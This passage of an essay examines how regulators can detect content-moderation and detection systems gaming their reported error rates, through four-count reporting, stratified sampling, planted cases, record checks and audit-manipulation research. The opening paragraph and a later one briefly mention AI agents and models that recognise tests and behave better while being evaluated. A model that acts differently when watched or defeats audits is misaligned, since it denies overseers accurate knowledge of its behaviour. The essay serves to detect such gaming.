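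The evidence so far comes mostly from AI agents on long tasks, not from content or fraud detectors. A small classifier that only produces a score can do less reasoning about its situation, and hash matching can do none. A company whose model recognises tests is not necessarily gaming them, because its staff, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, may not know. The company is gaming them if its staff find out that the detector does better in tests and still publish the test results as its normal performance.

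### Blaming the other mandate

A company that fails one mandate can claim the other left it no choice. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. The company said it had acted in line with its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency replied that the order didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then acknowledged that the order hadn't required it to disable the accounts, but still said the researchers' tool put users' privacy at risk.

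Banks can misuse the ban on tipping off suspects in the same way, although US banks may discuss the facts behind a suspicious activity report. A bank that refuses to tell any customer why it closed their account may have misunderstood the rule, or may be using it as an excuse for not keeping a proper record of its reasons.

A platform that removes too many lawful posts can also blame its duty to remove illegal ones, even if a better classifier would have let it comply with both mandates. Some conflicts are real, so a regulator can't dismiss every such claim. A company acting in good faith should be able to identify the two provisions that conflict, describe the alternatives it tried and give each alternative's error rates. Volkswagen faced a real conflict and could have described it to regulators, or sold fewer diesel cars in the US.

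## How can a regulator detect that the trade-off is being gamed?

A regulator should start by demanding both error rates for the same cases, at the same threshold and on the same date. This would stop the platform in the earlier example from pairing the recall of its loose setting with the precision of its strict one. The platform could still choose easy cases or falsify its records, so the regulator also needs tests that the platform can't prepare for.

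### Four counts instead of two percentages

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, note that four counts (correct flags, wrong flags, misses and harmless items left alone) are enough to calculate any of the usual measures. At its loose setting, the platform would have to report 950 correct flags, about 100,000 wrong ones, 50 misses and about 9.9 million lawful posts left up. Anyone could then calculate that its precision is 0.9%, even if the platform advertises a different figure.

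The DSA requires less of platforms, because it lets each one choose which indicators of accuracy to publish. Accuracy, meaning the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor indicator when harm is rare. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that removed news-site comments containing any of ten words. It classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

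A regulator can check whether a system has really improved by having the old and new versions classify the same recent posts. Suppose the platform reports that a new classifier raised recall from 80% to 90% without more wrong flags. If the old version also catches 90% of the illegal posts in the recent sample, the reported gain came from the posts becoming easier to classify.

### Why misses are expensive to count

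Wrong flags are easy to count because the platform has a list of everything it flagged. The strict setting produces about 10,800 flags a day. If the regulator's staff check a random sample of 1,000 and find that 926 are wrong, they can estimate that the platform flagged about 10,000 lawful posts that day, give or take 175. At a minute per flag, one person could check the sample in three days.

Nobody has a list of the illegal posts that the classifier missed. The simplest way to estimate recall is to examine a random sample of all posts, but only 1 in 10,000 is illegal, so the regulator has to examine a million posts to find about 100 illegal ones. If the classifier flagged 80 of those, its estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of:

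1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points

The true figure could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Examining the million posts would take one person about 2,800 working days, and halving the margin would take four times as long. A platform could let its recall fall by several percentage points and be fairly confident that this kind of test wouldn't prove it.

### Looking where the misses probably are

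Wei and colleagues reduce the labeling work with *stratified sampling*. A second classifier scores the posts the platform left up and sorts them into bands. People then label a random sample from each band, and the regulator weights each band's results by the band's size. The regulator can sample more posts from the bands where the share of illegal posts is most uncertain. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide which posts are illegal.

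The researchers tried this on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, using comments from December 2022. They calculated how many comments people would have to label to estimate the share of attacks still visible to within a fifth of its value. Four of the forums show the range of results:

| Forum | Labels with random sampling | Labels with stratified sampling | Saving | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
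| r/wow | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15% |
| r/politics | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 10% |
| r/legaladvice | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 84% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18% |

The recall figures are upper limits because the researchers had no complete record of removed comments and assumed that every removal was a correctly identified attack. On r/legaladvice, moderators also remove many comments for being off topic, so the true figure there is probably well below 84%. The figures also combine removals by people and by software, whereas the DSA requirement covers only the software.

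Attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments in these forums. On the example platform, only about 1 in 50,000 of the posts left up at the strict setting is illegal. Suppose a second classifier sorts those posts like this:

| Score | Posts left up | Illegal posts among them | Posts the regulator labels | Illegal posts it should find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 150 | 10,000 | 75 |
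| Medium | 980,000 | 40 | 49,000 | 2 |
| Low | About 9 million | 10 | 50,000 | Probably none |

The regulator labels 109,000 posts instead of a million. It doubles the 75, multiplies the 2 by 20 and adds the results to estimate that the platform missed 190 illegal posts, close to the true figure of 200. That gives an estimated recall of 81%.

The recall estimate is least reliable in the low band. Finding nothing in 50,000 posts is compatible with as many as 540 illegal posts among the 9 million, in which case recall would be only 52%. In about one audit in 18, the regulator would find an illegal post in this band, and its estimate of recall would fall to 68%. The method therefore works much better for insults on a forum than for very rare crimes. The regulator should also choose the second classifier itself, since a platform might choose one that misses the same posts as its own classifier.

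### Planted cases and surprise dates

A regulator can plant test cases instead of searching for rare real ones. If it plants 400 illegal items and the system catches 320, it can estimate recall on similar items at 80%, within about four percentage points. It can also plant lawful items that resemble illegal ones to check whether the system catches more illegal items only by flagging everything suspicious. The US Department of Homeland Security used this method in 2015, when undercover investigators carried mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. Screeners missed them in 67 of 70 tests, according to ABC News.

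Planted cases measure performance only on the kinds of case that the regulator thought of. Some, such as real child-abuse images, are also illegal to plant. A regulator could instead have a harmless picture's hash added to the list of known images and then upload that picture. This would test the hash matching but not a classifier for new images.

Companies may also recognise the tester. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The app showed those officials cars that didn't exist. Uber defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, but then said it would stop using Greyball against local regulators. A regulator that always tests from new accounts or its own offices risks being identified and deceived in the same way.

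A platform or its model may behave better during a test, but a regulator can get around this by sampling real decisions. In December, for example, it could choose a day in October and ask for the platform's decisions from that day. The platform can't add reviewers to a day that has passed, and a model that behaves better in tests would have had no test to detect. Measurements on ordinary roads similarly revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more than they did in laboratory tests.

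The regulator needs the platform to have kept the posts, including those it removed, and privacy law may limit how long it can keep them. The platform could also alter the records before handing them over. To guard against this, the regulator can require the platform to submit a digital fingerprint of each day's records that night, since any later edit would change the fingerprint. This doesn't help if the platform recorded something false in the first place.

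### What a company's records can reveal

A regulator can use a log of threshold changes to catch a platform that adjusts its system for a test. If the threshold fell on the Monday when a recall test began and rose again on the Friday, the platform should have to explain why. But the platform could get the same effect without changing the threshold, such as by temporarily scanning accounts that it usually exempts or by rewording the instructions to a language model. The log should therefore cover every change that can alter a decision. The platform can also run the same 10,000 old posts through the live system every night, so that a change in the results with no matching log entry reveals an unlogged change to the system.

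Results that cluster just inside a target are another warning sign, as with the English ambulance services that recorded so many eight-minute responses. Suppose a platform must answer complaints within 24 hours, and it answers 1,200 in the last hour before the deadline but only 40 in the hour after. Staff may be working to the deadline, as the rule intends. The regulator can check whether anyone edited the recorded times and whether decisions in that last hour are worse than others. A company that expects the regulator to look for clusters can spread its false times more evenly.

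Appeals can reveal wrongful removals, but a company can appear more accurate by discouraging appeals or rejecting good ones. The regulator can send a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed, to independent reviewers. If the reviewers would reverse 40% of the sampled removals but the company reverses only 5% of those appealed, its appeal results are a poor guide to its mistakes. Reviewers may disagree with the company about borderline posts, so they should record how clear each mistake was.

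Regulators can also compare what a company tells each of them. The example platform might give Ofcom the recall of its loose setting and the ICO the false positive rate of its strict one, and only someone who reads both statements would notice the mismatch. Regulators need legal power to share this information and must allow for innocent differences in dates and definitions. A company can remove most of the doubt by sending all its regulators the same four counts.

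### Eleven seconds for each flag

Staffing records are a simple test of whether human review is real. In the design with three bands, people review 10,099 flags a day. If the platform employs five reviewers who each work six hours, they have:

5 × 6 × 3,600 / 10,099 = 10.7 seconds per flag

If each flag takes a minute to review, the platform would need 28 reviewers. A regulator can check that number against payroll records, which are harder to falsify than a statement that "a person reviews every removal". The DSA already requires very large platforms to publish how many moderation staff they have for each official EU language. A regulator should find it easy to question a platform that lists two Estonian speakers but claims that people review thousands of Estonian posts a day.

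The regulator can also check the reviewers' decisions. Only about 200 of the 10,099 flags are correct, so careful reviewers should reject more than nine in ten. If they approve nearly all of them, either the classifier is far more accurate than it was in testing or nobody is examining the flags. A manager could hide the lack of review by telling reviewers to reject a fixed share. To detect this, the regulator can add 200 plainly lawful posts to the queue and count how many of those flags the reviewers approve. This also tests whether reviewers can recognise the classifier's mistakes, which having enough staff doesn't prove.

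### Audits that a company can manipulate

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies an auditor who sends cases to a model and sees only its answers, and who wants to know whether the model treats two groups differently. After the audit, the company may replace the model with any other that gives the same answers on those cases. The audit is *manipulation-proof* if every model the company could substitute has nearly the same gap between the groups.

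A regulator can detect gaming when its auditor knows that the company uses a simple kind of model. Suppose a bank stops every payment above a single limit somewhere between £0 and £10,000. The auditor tests a payment of £5,000, then one of £2,500 or £7,500 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After seven tests the auditor knows the limit to within £80. The bank can't change the limit by more than that without contradicting an answer it has already given.

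A large neural network leaves the company much more freedom, because it can memorise the right answer to each audit question and behave differently everywhere else. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a company's models can fit any data, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. In its experiments, models with more capacity to fit data were harder to audit reliably. Both papers concern differences between groups, but a company could manipulate an audit of recall in the same way. These results strengthen the case for checking live decisions and for keeping a sealed copy of the model that the auditor tested.

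*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model and see its outputs. With access to the model's internal workings, they can search for weaknesses more thoroughly and sometimes work out why it produced a particular output. They also benefit from what the paper calls "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

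Internal documents may be more useful than the model to a regulator investigating gaming. A rule that exempts certain accounts from scanning may be in a separate program, where an expert studying the classifier would never find it. Internal test results can also show that managers knew a published figure was wrong, which distinguishes gaming from an honest mistake.

Companies object that this access could expose trade secrets or help criminals evade detection. Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors work in secure rooms on the company's premises or through software that lets them run tests without copying the model, backed by legal duties of confidentiality. These precautions reduce the risk but take time and money, so a regulator might reserve full access for cases where a cheaper test has found something suspicious.

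### A public database of moderation decisions

Since September 2023, the largest platforms in the EU have had to send the reasons for each moderation decision to a public database run by the European Commission. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million of these records from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. This difference doesn't show that TikTok removes too much or X too little, because the two have different users, rules and ways of counting.

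*The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared eight platforms' entries in the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies. X had the most. It stated in the database that it relied solely on non-automated methods, but described automated enforcement in its own report. The study covered 353 million records from the database's first 100 days, so some of the errors may reflect early problems with the system or a form that didn't suit every platform. Even so, the comparison took little effort and gave regulators a way to decide where to ask questions.

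Neither error rate can be calculated from the database. It doesn't contain the posts, which are needed to judge whether a removal was correct, and it has no entries for illegal posts that stayed up. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators can ask very large platforms for non-public data, which could fill some of these gaps. Platforms may resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

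### Britain's standards for detection tools

Any detection tool that Ofcom orders a company to use must first meet the government's accuracy standards. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September after advice from Ofcom (CSEA is child sexual exploitation and abuse). The May draft, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), required developers to evaluate their tool's false positive rate but set no maximum rate for false positives or misses. Unless the government added a limit to the final text, a tool can meet the standards at any error rate its developer can justify.

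Under the draft, an assessor awards each question five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, and none for evidence that is missing or appears misleading. The points become a score out of 100 for each objective and for each of four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. A tool needs 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each principle.

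Ofcom also published sample questions. If the real assessment used the same ones, a tool could just pass on technical performance like this:

| Objective | Points for each question | Score | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Quality of the test data | 5, 5, 1 | 73 | 40 |
| Reproducible results | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Comparison with human judgement | 5, 1, 0 | 40 | 40 |
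| Technical performance as a whole | 45 out of 75 | 60 | 60 |

The zero under performance metrics could be for evidence that appeared misleading, and the tool would still reach 80. It could even be for the question that asks for the false positive rate, although Ofcom says reporting this rate is mandatory and would presumably reject an application without it. The draft also requires an overall score of 60, but this adds nothing because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principles, each of which must already reach 60.

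Grading evidence has advantages over a fixed limit. To earn five points on overall performance, a developer needs independent verification and results broken down by type of content and language, which makes it harder to hide a weakness behind an average. Studies lasting less than six months earn only one point on the question about performance over time. Assessors can also ask how the developer set its thresholds. But a well-documented tool that wrongly flags 1% of lawful posts could outscore a poorly documented one that wrongly flags 0.01%. On the example platform, the first tool would wrongly flag 100,000 posts a day and the second 1,000.

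Britain's National Crime Agency suggested testing every tool on the same data, with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless items. Ofcom declined to require this of developers because it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the tests honestly or had processed the data to improve their results. This is a good reason not to let developers test their own tools, but it has less force if someone else runs the tests.

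In 2024, Ofcom considered mandatory independent testing of detection tools. Ofcom or an outside assessor would have run competing tools on the same data, with precautions against using material that developers had already seen. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom rejected the idea "for now", citing legal, technical and cost concerns. It may still arrange independent tests of how a tool works on a particular platform before ordering that platform to use it.

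Accreditation therefore leaves the decision about error rates until later. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must get a report from an independent expert, warn the company and consider its reply. It must also consider the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and it expects to look at the false positive rate at this stage. An order can last up to three years, and Ofcom must review the company's compliance before the order ends. Ofcom had not tried any of this by February 2026, when Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* recorded that it had issued no orders because the standards were not yet in place.

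### A braking test with two ways to fail

US car regulators took a more direct approach to the same problem. An automatic braking system that reacted to every shadow would do well in a collision-avoidance test but would be dangerous on a motorway. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard that tests for both missed and unnecessary braking. New cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and must brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. To test for unnecessary braking, the car is driven over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and, separately, between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds braking of more than a quarter of the force of gravity.

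US carmakers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA checks some by buying them from dealers as a customer would. The manufacturer therefore can't supply a specially prepared car, though it could still write software that detects the test track and changes how the car performs there.

Two test scenarios can rule out a system that brakes at everything, but they can't measure how often an ordinary system brakes by mistake. A car that wrongly braked at one steel plate in 50 would pass a single run 98% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, NHTSA would need about 3,000 runs without a mistake. Drivers' complaints can reveal problems that the track tests miss. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden, unexpected braking.

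A similar test for content detection would require a tool to flag a set of illegal items and not flag a set of lawful items that look illegal. An independent tester would have to keep both sets secret and replace them regularly. This would give Ofcom a minimum standard for each kind of error without requiring it to set one false positive rate for every service.

The braking standard hasn't yet been shown to work on the road. As issued, it gives most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, their main US trade association asked a federal appeals court to overturn it. The association had earlier argued that available technology couldn't meet the standard's requirements for avoiding collisions.
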